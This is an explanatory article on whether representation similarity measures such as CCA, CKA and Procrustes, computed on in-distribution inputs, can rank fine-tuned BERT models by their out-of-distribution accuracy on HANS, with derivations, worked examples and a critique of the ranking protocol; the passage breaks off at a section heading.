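# Do representation similarity measures predict the out-of-distribution accuracy of fine-tuned language models?

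## What does it mean to predict out-of-distribution accuracy from hidden representations?

A representation similarity measure compares two neural networks using their activations, the numbers that their artificial neurons output. It takes the activations that both networks produce on the same inputs and returns a single number for how far apart the two sets are. Researchers have mostly used such measures to study how networks learn and how their layers differ. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether distances between fine-tuned language models correlate with differences in the models' accuracy on data unlike their training data. If so, a developer could learn something about a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs just from how it processes familiar ones.

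A language model such as BERT gains its general language ability in pretraining, which is training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a particular task. For a classification task, the developer typically adds a small classifier on top of the model, gives the classifier random starting weights, and feeds in the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so changing only the seed produces a different model.

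One example task is natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A standard training set is MNLI, with about 392,000 labelled pairs. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "Finally she turned back to him", the hypothesis is "She turned to him", and the correct label is entailment. MNLI also includes pairs that are held out from training but come from the same source as the training pairs. A model's accuracy on these is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

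Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on inputs from a different source than the training data. For a model trained on MNLI, one such source is HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. They generated its sentences from templates so that shortcuts based on word overlap would fail, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes. One HANS-style premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer", with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it.

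The shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the MNLI training pairs with complete overlap: 2,139 are entailments, 69 are neutral and 172 are contradictions. So the shortcut is right on 90% of these pairs, and the whole training set contains only 241 direct counterexamples.

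### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI one hundred times, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The models behaved similarly on MNLI's held-out pairs, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all hundred models got 6,526 right and all hundred got 526 wrong.

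The models' accuracies on HANS diverged, but only on some types of sentence pairs. HANS has two labels, so McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", and chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives accuracy across the hundred models on pairs labeled non-entailment, where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| Kind of HANS pair | Example (premise / hypothesis) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
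|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five kinds | (the five rows below) | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
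| – conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| – passive | The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 3% | 24% | 13% |

Most of the variation between models is in the lexical-overlap pairs. All hundred models failed on passives, and nearly all did badly on the subsequence pairs (where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise). On the other half of HANS, where the shortcuts happen to give the right answer, every model scored at least 93% in each category. A test that every model fails or every model passes can't be used to rank them, so the lexical-overlap score is the natural one to predict, and Ding and colleagues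 chose it. Even on this score, the best of the hundred models reached only 55%, barely above chance.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions do equally well on the training objective, so small random differences in initial weights and data order determine which one a training run reaches.

### Why in-distribution accuracy cannot choose between them

ID accuracy on MNLI is too coarse a measure to detect the difference that matters on HANS. If MNLI's held-out set has the same share of shortcut-breaking pairs as its training set, it contains about six of them. Getting all six right instead of all six wrong raises accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. That is far smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.4 points for an accuracy near 84% on 9,815 pairs.

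Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built an extreme case in which two rules fit the training data perfectly. Each training example consists of two numbers and an answer that equals both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. Given 17 and 5, however, the first rule yields 19 and the second yields 3. After plain fine-tuning on such examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, gave the first rule's answer in 65.3% of the tests that separate the rules and the second rule's answer in 34.7%. More held-out data from the training distribution would not help predict this split, because both rules score 100% on such data.

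A straightforward way to estimate out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is to test the model on some OOD data, and the sample may not need to be large. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OPT model and found that 50 random labelled OOD examples were enough to distinguish the checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) that generalised well from those that did not. Scores on the 50 examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full OOD set.

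This is a serious objection to more elaborate methods. Anyone who can write fifty examples of the inputs they worry about should probably test the model on them first. But that requires knowing what to worry about. Researchers built HANS because they already suspected the overlap shortcut. A signal from ordinary inputs would be useful when nobody has yet thought of the failure, or when the inputs a model will meet in use are not available beforehand.

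### Does the variation persist in newer models?

BERT is old and small by current standards, and better pretrained models score much higher on HANS, but their accuracy can still vary between seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a later model of similar size with stronger pretraining, on MNLI with three seeds each. On lexical-overlap pairs whose correct answer is non-entailment, BERT averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, compared with 0.19 points on MNLI. RoBERTa averaged 80.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but RoBERTa's is not negligible.

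Model size seems to help too. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports HANS accuracy averaged over both labels. BERT-base got 69%, with a standard deviation of 4 over 16 runs, and the larger RoBERTa-large got 82%, with a standard deviation of 1 over three runs. With a different training program, BERT-base got 54% on HANS, though its MNLI accuracy was about 84% both times. Evidently, incidental choices other than the seed can also change OOD accuracy while leaving ID accuracy about the same.

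Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters on 16 examples, repeating this with ten different draws of examples. HANS accuracy varied widely between runs. Picking the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy led to good OOD accuracy only for the largest models. Their seed changed which examples the model trained on, a bigger change than reordering them, so this is not an exact repeat of the BERT experiment at a larger scale.

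The closest recent parallel to the BERT results comes from speech recognition, though with far fewer runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes audio, with six seeds. All trainable weights started at the same values, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. On held-out recordings from the training source, the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the model gets wrong) varied by 0.04 percentage points across seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best ID result did worst. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the error rate varied by 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

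*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) suggests that OOD accuracy doesn't always vary much between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model. Yang and Park pretrained small Transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. ID accuracy was again a poor guide to OOD accuracy. But when they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each with different data orders, most kept roughly the same OOD accuracy, and only models on the borderline between generalising and failing varied much. The pretraining seed affected OOD accuracy more than the data order did. The HANS results look compatible with this, since BERT-base's accuracy varies between runs on subject-object swaps, where some runs succeed, but hardly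 at all on passives, where none do.

Behaviour other than accuracy can also depend on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), repeatedly fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same instruction data produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a current large language model with a hundred seeds and reports ID and OOD accuracy for each. Cost is the likely reason. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes comparisons across several seeds as rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

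### The hypothesis about hidden representations

If models give nearly the same outputs on ordinary inputs, the next place to look for differences is their hidden layers. A layer's representation of *n* inputs is the *p* × *n* table of activations that its *p* neurons produce on those inputs. BERT-base has 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons each, so a single layer produces 768 numbers per input, while the classifier outputs just one of three labels. Models that choose the same labels can therefore have quite different representations.

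The hypothesis is that models that solve a task in different ways also represent ordinary inputs differently. Suppose one model relies on word overlap and another on who did what to whom. Both label the pair about the woman turning to him as entailment. Only the second model's answer depends on which word is the subject and which is the object, so we would expect the two models' activations to differ on this pair, even though it is an ordinary MNLI example unlike those in HANS.

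There are two good reasons to doubt that hidden representations can predict out-of-distribution accuracy. First, pretrained BERT already contains much information about syntax, and Bhargava and colleagues cite work suggesting that fine-tuned models may not use it. Two models could then hold nearly the same information about subjects and objects and differ mainly in how the last step uses it. Second, changing the seed also changes activations in ways that don't affect performance on HANS, and a distance measure includes all the changes. Ding and colleagues expected correlations well below 1 for this second reason. Using only representations of MNLI inputs, they still found a moderate rank correlation (agreement between two orderings, from -1 to 1) on the hundred BERT models, but a much weaker one on other models whose pretraining seed also varied.

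Predicting OOD accuracy here means ranking models by it, using distances computed only from ID inputs. This is easy to confuse with OOD detection and accuracy estimation, which share its vocabulary. OOD detection identifies which individual inputs are unlike a single model's training data. Accuracy estimation takes a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new source and estimates how many the model gets right, for instance from its confidence on each. A ranking includes no accuracy figures, so even a perfect ordering of the hundred BERT models would not show that the top one gets nearly half of the lexical-overlap pairs wrong.

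## How do CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes measure the distance between two representations?

Comparing two models neuron by neuron doesn't work in general, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Neuron 5 in one model may correspond to neuron 212 in another, or to a mixture of thirty neurons. A similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences between two sets of activations and count the rest. CCA, CKA and Procrustes ignore different things, so they can give different answers about which of two models is closer to a third.

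### The activation matrix

Let *A* be the *p* × *n* activation matrix of one layer in the first model, with neurons as rows and inputs as columns, and let *B* be the matrix for the second model on the same inputs in the same order. (Many papers put the inputs in the rows instead, which moves the transposes in their formulas.)

Before any distance is measured, each representation matrix A is centred and normalised, as Ding and colleagues did. Centring subtracts the mean of each neuron's row from that row, so a constant offset in a neuron's output has no effect. Normalisation divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their paper describes centring as subtracting each column's mean, but the columns of its matrices are inputs, and the formulas require subtracting each neuron's mean.

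The measures are easiest to compare through the singular value decomposition, which splits a centred representation into principal components. Each component has a pattern, a list of *n* numbers for how strongly it appears in each input, and a singular value σ for its overall strength. In a model fine-tuned on MNLI, the largest component might be high for entailment pairs and low for contradictions. The patterns are uncorrelated with one another, and each has norm 1. In a normalised matrix, the squared singular values add up to 1, so σ² is the component's share of the variance.

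### CCA and its two variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in a 1936 paper, finds a weighted sum of *A*'s neurons and a weighted sum of *B*'s neurons whose values across the inputs have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of weighted sums with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, given that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier one from the same model. CCA keeps adding pairs in this way until one of the models has no dimensions left.

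No actual search is necessary. As Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, explain, one can first whiten each representation, meaning transform it so that all its directions have equal variance and no correlation with each other. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of the matrix

(AAᵀ)^(−1/2) · ABᵀ · (BBᵀ)^(−1/2)

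There are *p* of them, each between 0 and 1, and there are two common ways to turn them into one distance:

mean CCA distance = 1 − (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ

mean squared CCA distance = 1 − (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ²

If the two layers have different widths, *p* is the smaller width. Squaring hardly changes a correlation of 0.95 but reduces one of 0.3 to 0.09, so weak correlations count for less in the second version.

Whitening discards how much variance each direction carries and keeps only the set of patterns that weighted sums of a model's neurons can produce. If two models can produce the same patterns, every correlation is 1 and the CCA distance is 0, even if a pattern that dominates one model is barely present in the other.

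This causes trouble when a layer contains many weak, noisy directions. Suppose two 200-neuron layers share 50 directions perfectly and fill the other 150 with faint, unrelated noise. The mean correlation is then about 0.25, although everything of any size matches. To deal with this, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed dropping the weak directions first. Their method has three steps:

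1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each representation and keep the largest components, enough of them to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced representations.
3. Average the correlations over *k*, the smaller of the two numbers of components kept, so that the distance is 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ ρᵢ.

In the example, SVCCA would drop the noise if it is faint enough and return a distance near 0. However, a component just inside the 99% cutoff gets the same weight as the largest one, while a component just outside gets none. Implementations can also measure the 99% differently. The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper specifies 99% of the variance, which normally means the sum of squared singular values, but the formula in its appendix sums the singular values themselves, which usually keeps more components.

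Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but gives them different weights:

PWCCA distance = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, aⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the *i*-th canonical pattern of *A*, scaled to length 1, aⱼ is the row of neuron *j*, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. A pattern that accounts for much of the neurons' activity gets a large weight. Morcos and colleagues had noticed that many canonical correlations keep changing after the network's performance has settled, and they took the corresponding directions to be noise. They also built artificial pairs of 200-neuron representations with a varying number of shared directions and weak noise in the rest. The more noise directions there were, the more the unweighted mean understated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA was the most stable.

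PWCCA's weights come from *A* only, so the distance from *A* to *B* can differ from the distance from *B* to *A*, and anyone using PWCCA has to choose which model supplies the weights. The weights also depend on how a pattern is spread over neurons, so rotating *A* can change the PWCCA distance even though it doesn't change the canonical correlations. For example, a pattern of strength 1 in a single neuron contributes 1 to the sum. If a rotation spreads it equally over two neurons, each has about 0.71 of it, and the contribution rises to about 1.41.

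### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how two models arrange the inputs relative to one another, without matching neurons. For each model, CKA takes the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives an *n* × *n* table, AᵀA for the first model and BᵀB for the second, in which a large entry means that the model processes the two inputs similarly. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is flattened into a vector. It is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

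Nobody needs to compute these large tables, because the same number comes from much smaller matrices:

linear CKA distance = 1 − ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖)

For BERT-base and the 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, AᵀA would have about 96 million entries, while ABᵀ has about 590,000. Linear CKA uses plain dot products. CKA can also use other similarity functions, or kernels, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results in most experiments with the main alternative, and Ding and colleagues used only the linear version.

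CKA is closer to CCA than it looks. Let cᵢⱼ be the correlation between the pattern of *A*'s *i*-th principal component and the pattern of *B*'s *j*-th. Kornblith and colleagues show that the two similarities (1 minus the distance) are

mean squared CCA similarity = (1/p) Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ²

linear CKA similarity = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the components. Both add up the squared correlations between components. CCA counts all of them equally, and CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components involved. A match between two components with 50% of the variance each has a weight of 0.25, and a match between two components with 1% each has a weight of 0.0001.

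### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes aligns representation *A* with representation *B* as closely as possible, using only rotations and reflections of the neuron space, and measures the remaining difference. These transformations are the matrices *R* with RᵀR = I, and they include reorderings of the neurons. The squared orthogonal Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖B − RA‖² over all such *R*.

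This minimum has an exact formula, which P. H. Schönemann published in 1966. Expanding the square gives

‖B − RA‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(R·ABᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on *R*, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. If the singular value decomposition of ABᵀ is USVᵀ, then R = VUᵀ does this, and the trace becomes the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ. This sum is the nuclear norm, nuc(ABᵀ) for short. The result is

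squared Procrustes distance = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 nuc(ABᵀ)

Ding and colleagues write AᵀB in this formula, which again assumes that inputs are rows. For normalised matrices, the first two terms are both 1 and the nuclear norm is between 0 and 1, so the squared Procrustes distance ranges from 0 to 2. The CCA and CKA distances range from 0 to 1.

Mean CCA is the nuclear norm of the whitened version of ABᵀ, divided by *p*, and mean squared CCA is its squared Frobenius norm, also divided by *p*. Procrustes and CKA are roughly the unwhitened counterparts of these two measures, with Procrustes using the nuclear norm of ABᵀ and CKA using its squared Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm adds up singular values while the squared Frobenius norm adds up their squares, and this difference turns out to matter a lot.

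The unsquared Procrustes distance is also a true metric. It obeys the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The squared distance can violate the triangle inequality, but squaring doesn't change the order of models by distance from a reference, so rank correlations stay the same.

Some theory connects this distance to what a network can do with a representation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations gives upper and lower bounds on the average difference between what linear decoders read out of them. But accuracy on HANS depends on one particular classifier rather than an average over decoders, and two models could agree on most readouts and differ on the one that tracks who did what to whom.

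### What each measure ignores

Centring makes all the measures insensitive to constant offsets, but they respond differently to other transformations. The table shows which transformations of either model's neuron space leave each distance unchanged.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Scaling everything by one factor | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA, mean squared CCA | Same | Same | Same |
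| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same only if the truncation keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change |
| Procrustes | Same | Same only after normalisation | Can change |

An invertible linear map is a linear transformation that can be undone. It can stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another, as long as it flattens none completely. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that such stretching can be a problem for SVCCA, because it can change which components pass the 99% cut.

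Raghu and colleagues consider it an advantage that CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps. A layer's activations are normally multiplied by a weight matrix next, so if one transforms the activations and applies the inverse transformation to those weights, the network's output does not change. On this view, two representations that differ by an invertible linear map are the same representation in different coordinates.

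Kornblith and colleagues object that invertible linear maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance, so a direction's variance affects what the next layer learns from it. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights have similar high-variance principal components, which suggests that the variances aren't accidental. A measure that ignores variance gives the same score to two networks that match only in their high-variance components as to two that match only in their low-variance ones. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales each neuron separately. This rescaling is an invertible linear map, yet it changes how a network behaves.

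CKA's sensitivity to size can also be a drawback. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), linear CKA responds to unequal scaling of features and to duplicated features, so it can be low for two networks that compute the same function. For example, if one model has ten copies of a neuron and another has one, the first has ten times the variance in that direction but no extra information.

Which measure best predicts OOD accuracy depends on what fine-tuning changes. Suppose every fine-tuned BERT still has a direction for word overlap and a direction for which noun is the subject, but in some models fine-tuning amplifies the first and shrinks the second. CCA would not detect this change, while CKA and Procrustes could. But if the later weights compensate for the change in size, the models behave identically, and the distance measured by CKA and Procrustes doesn't reflect any difference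 in accuracy. Finding out which case is more common requires testing fine-tuned models.

A measure may not even need to ignore rotations when it compares models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. These models start with the same neurons in the same positions, and a short fine-tuning run probably leaves most of that correspondence intact. Models with different pretraining seeds have no such correspondence, so comparing them requires some kind of alignment.

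### A worked example

Suppose two normalised representations, *A* and *B*, each have three principal components. The components have identical patterns in both models and differ only in their shares of the variance, which are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) in *A* and (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) in *B*. From *A* to *B*, most of the third component's variance moves to the second.

The CCA distance is 0 because the two sets of patterns are the same, so all three canonical correlations are 1. The PWCCA distance is also 0, since any weighted average of ones is 1. The SVCCA distance is 0 whether SVCCA keeps two or three components of *B*.

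For the other two measures, call the singular values σᵢ and τᵢ. They are the square roots of the variance shares. Neither measure changes under rotation, so we can rotate each neuron space until each neuron carries exactly one component. Then ABᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢτᵢ. Its nuclear norm is the sum of these entries, and its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. Substituting these into the general formulas gives

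squared Procrustes distance = Σσᵢ² + Στᵢ² − 2Σσᵢτᵢ = Σ(σᵢ − τᵢ)²

CKA distance = 1 − Σσᵢ²τᵢ² / √(Σσᵢ⁴ · Στᵢ⁴)

Procrustes compares the singular values directly, and CKA compares their squares, as Ding and colleagues point out in their discussion of this special case. With the numbers filled in:

| Component | Share in A | Share in B | σ | τ | (σ − τ)² | σ²τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.8100 |
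| Second | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.224 | 0.300 | 0.0058 | 0.0045 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.100 | 0.0153 | 0.0005 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | | 0.0211 | 0.8150 |

The squared Procrustes distance is therefore about 0.021. For CKA, the sums of fourth powers are 0.8150 for *A* and 0.8182 for *B*. The square root of their product is 0.8166, so the CKA distance is 1 − 0.8150/0.8166, or about 0.002.

The measures have different scales, and a ranking depends only on the order of distances within one measure, so 0.002 being smaller than 0.021 doesn't by itself show that CKA is less sensitive. It is fairer to compare how much of the similarity comes from the first component. That share is 99.4% in the CKA sum (0.8100 of 0.8150), 91% in the Procrustes sum Σσᵢτᵢ (0.900 of 0.989), and one third in mean CCA, where all three components contribute equally. CKA therefore compares almost only the largest component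 here, and changes in the other two can hardly affect it.

A second, more extreme pair of models shows how this can distort an ordering. In each model, one large component has half the variance, and 500 small components have 0.1% each. The large components have identical patterns, but the small components of one model are uncorrelated with those of the other.

| Distance | First pair: same patterns, slightly different variances | Second pair: half of the variance unrelated |
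|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0 | 0.998 |
| Linear CKA | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Squared Procrustes | 0.021 | 1.000 |

CKA gives the two pairs about the same distance, even though the models in the second pair share nothing in half of their variance. Mean CCA, at the other extreme, gives the second pair nearly the maximum distance, because only one of the 501 correlations is 1 and the rest are 0. The shared component hardly counts, although it has half of the variance. The Procrustes distance is in between, at half of its maximum, which matches the half of the variance that the models don't share.

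Even so, Procrustes isn't necessarily the right measure for every purpose. CKA's low sensitivity to the 500 small components is appropriate if they are random noise from the seed, but CKA will miss an important difference if some of them carry the syntactic information that a model needs on HANS. Only experiments can show which is true of fine-tuned language models, which is a good reason to test the measures against actual OOD accuracy.

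### What a comparison requires in practice

Both models must process the same inputs in the same order, so that column 17 of *A* and column 17 of *B* describe the same sentence pair. CCA and CKA can compare layers of different widths. The rotation in the Procrustes definition assumes equal widths, but Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that the nuclear norm formula also works without them. Corresponding layers in fine-tuned copies of one model have the same width.

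These comparisons also require choosing a layer. Ding and colleagues computed distances separately for every layer of BERT and averaged the resulting rank correlations. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses the last hidden layer unless otherwise stated. That layer is closest to the model's answer, but models with different OOD accuracy may differ more at another layer.

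With language models, we must also choose how to represent each input as a single vector. These models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a vector for every token, but the matrix needs one column per input. For BERT, a natural choice is the vector of the special first token, CLS, because the classifier uses that vector to make its prediction. Models that read text from left to right, such as SmolLM2, have no CLS token, so the benchmark uses the final token's vector. It also tests the average over all tokens. These choices produce different matrices, which can change the measured distance. The average retains more about the individual words, while the token used by the classifier mostly reflects the information the model uses for its prediction.

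The number of inputs matters most for CCA. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it gives every pair of models the same score once the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, assuming the activations are not degenerate. Weighted sums of the neurons' activations can then produce any pattern over the inputs, so every canonical correlation is 1 for any two models. For this reason, Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for their image models.

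CCA can overstate similarity even when there are more inputs than neurons. With 1,000 inputs, each neuron's centred activations form a vector in a 999-dimensional space. Two BERT-base layers with 768 neurons each must then share at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions. At least 537 of the 768 correlations are therefore exactly 1, and the mean CCA similarity is at least about 0.70, however different the models are. This forced overlap disappears at 1,537 inputs, but chance correlations remain and shrink only as the number of inputs grows further. CKA and Procrustes stay usable with fewer inputs than neurons, although small samples bias them too. MNLI has 9,815 held-out pairs, nearly 13 times the number of neurons in a BERT-base layer, so all the measures can be computed on them.

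## How is a distance turned into a ranking, and does the method really need no OOD data?

A distance between two models doesn't show which of them is better. To rank a hundred models, one needs a fixed point to measure from and some reason to expect accuracy to fall as the distance from it grows. Ding and colleagues use a reference model as the fixed point. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Collect a set of models that differ in some respect, such as the fine-tuning seed.
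2. Choose one of them as the reference. If the behaviour of interest is accuracy, choose the most accurate model.
3. For every model in the set, compute the distance between its representation and the reference's, and the gap between the two models' accuracies, ignoring the sign.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

For the hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, OOD accuracy is the lexical-overlap score on HANS. Each model has a single score, so the reference is the same model at every layer, but its distances to the other models vary by layer.

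### Rank correlation as a count of pairs

Suppose the reference gets 55% of an OOD test right, and five other models have the following scores and distances.

| Model | OOD accuracy | Gap to reference | Distance to reference | Rank by gap | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 7 points | 0.14 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 41% | 14 points | 0.11 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 25 points | 0.29 | 3 | 5 |
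| 4 | 22% | 33 points | 0.20 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 9% | 46 points | 0.24 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on the ranks instead of the raw values. Without ties, it depends only on *d*, the difference between a model's two ranks, and on the number of models *n*:

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs, and the distances put three of these in the wrong order: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 3 and 5. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs:

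tau = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

Tau converts directly into a success rate. Let *C* be the number of correctly ordered pairs and *N* the number of all pairs. If there are no ties, the other N − C pairs are in the wrong order, so tau = (2C − N) / N, and therefore

C / N = (1 + tau) / 2

In the example this gives 70%, as it should. PWCCA, the best of the three main measures, has an average tau of 0.41 on the hundred BERT models, so it orders about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

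Rho is often larger than tau for the same data, so a rho from one paper shouldn't be compared with a tau from another. Rho also gives more weight to large displacements. Model 3, which is two places off, contributes half of Σd². Neither coefficient accounts for the size of the accuracy differences. Ranking models 1 and 2 in the wrong order, though they are 7 points apart, lowers tau as much as doing the same with models 3 and 5, which are 21 points apart.

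The protocol has a small flaw in step 3, which covers every model in the set, including the reference. The reference's distance to itself and its accuracy gap are both 0, so it comes first in both rankings and every pair that includes it counts as correct. Adding the reference to the toy example raises tau from 0.4 to 0.6 and rho from 0.6 to 0.77, although the distances are no better at predicting accuracy.

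The published p-values indicate that Ding and colleagues included the reference. For PWCCA at layer 9, they report a tau of 0.475 with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹². The standard one-sided formula gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² for 100 models and 1.6 × 10⁻¹² for 99, and only the first is within rounding error. Including the reference has little effect, because it is in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 models. Leaving it out lowers PWCCA's average tau from 0.412 to 0.400 and its average rho from 0.568 to 0.555. Every measure gets the same benefit from including it, so their order doesn't change.

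### Finding the reference takes labelled OOD data

Ding and colleagues conclude from the HANS result that the measures can detect OOD differences "without access to OOD data". The distances use only MNLI inputs, but the protocol as a whole does need OOD data, because its reference is the model with the highest HANS accuracy. Finding that model means running all hundred models on labelled HANS pairs, which already gives the full ranking without the distances.

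The protocol is still sound as a test of similarity measures. Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether the distances respond to differences in behaviour, and for that purpose they can use the behaviour to choose which model to measure the distances from. But the correlation doesn't show how well the method would rank models whose OOD accuracy is unknown. The protocol relies in two ways on knowing which model is best, and someone ranking such models wouldn't know that.

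First, a distance can at best show how much a model's accuracy differs from the reference's, not whether it is higher or lower. If the reference is the best model, a larger gap always means lower accuracy, so ordering models by gap is the same as ordering them by accuracy. This is no longer true when the reference has middling accuracy. If model 3 in the example is the reference, the smallest gap is to model 4 (8 points), followed by model 2 (11), model 1 (18), model 5 (21) and the old reference (25). Even distances that matched these gaps perfectly would put the worst and best models next to each other at the far end of the ranking.

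The second is the reason Ding and colleagues give for their choice. They suggest that a low-accuracy model may lie on the periphery of the space of models, far from the accurate ones but possibly even further from other inaccurate models that make different mistakes. If such a model were the reference, another equally inaccurate model would have a small accuracy gap but a large distance, whereas the method needs small gaps to go with small distances. So a user who picks a reference at random might get a much lower correlation than the published one, or even a negative one.

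How much lower is unclear, because every correlation in the paper uses the best model as the reference. Ding and colleagues did draw 2,000 random samples of 100 models with replacement, using the best model in each sample as the reference. About 37% of such samples leave out the overall best model, so another strong model must often have been the reference. But they used the samples only to compare the measures, and they don't report how much the correlations varied. Anyone could easily repeat the test with each of the hundred models as the reference, because the paper's code repository, *sim metric*, links to the precomputed embeddings and accuracy scores.

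Fifty labelled examples would probably do better than PWCCA here too, as they did for the OPT checkpoints of Mosbach and colleagues. The hundred models' lexical-overlap scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the sampling error on 50 random pairs is about 6 points, so scores on those pairs would correlate at roughly 0.9 with the full scores. PWCCA's rank correlation is 0.57 even with the best possible reference.

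### A model known to be robust

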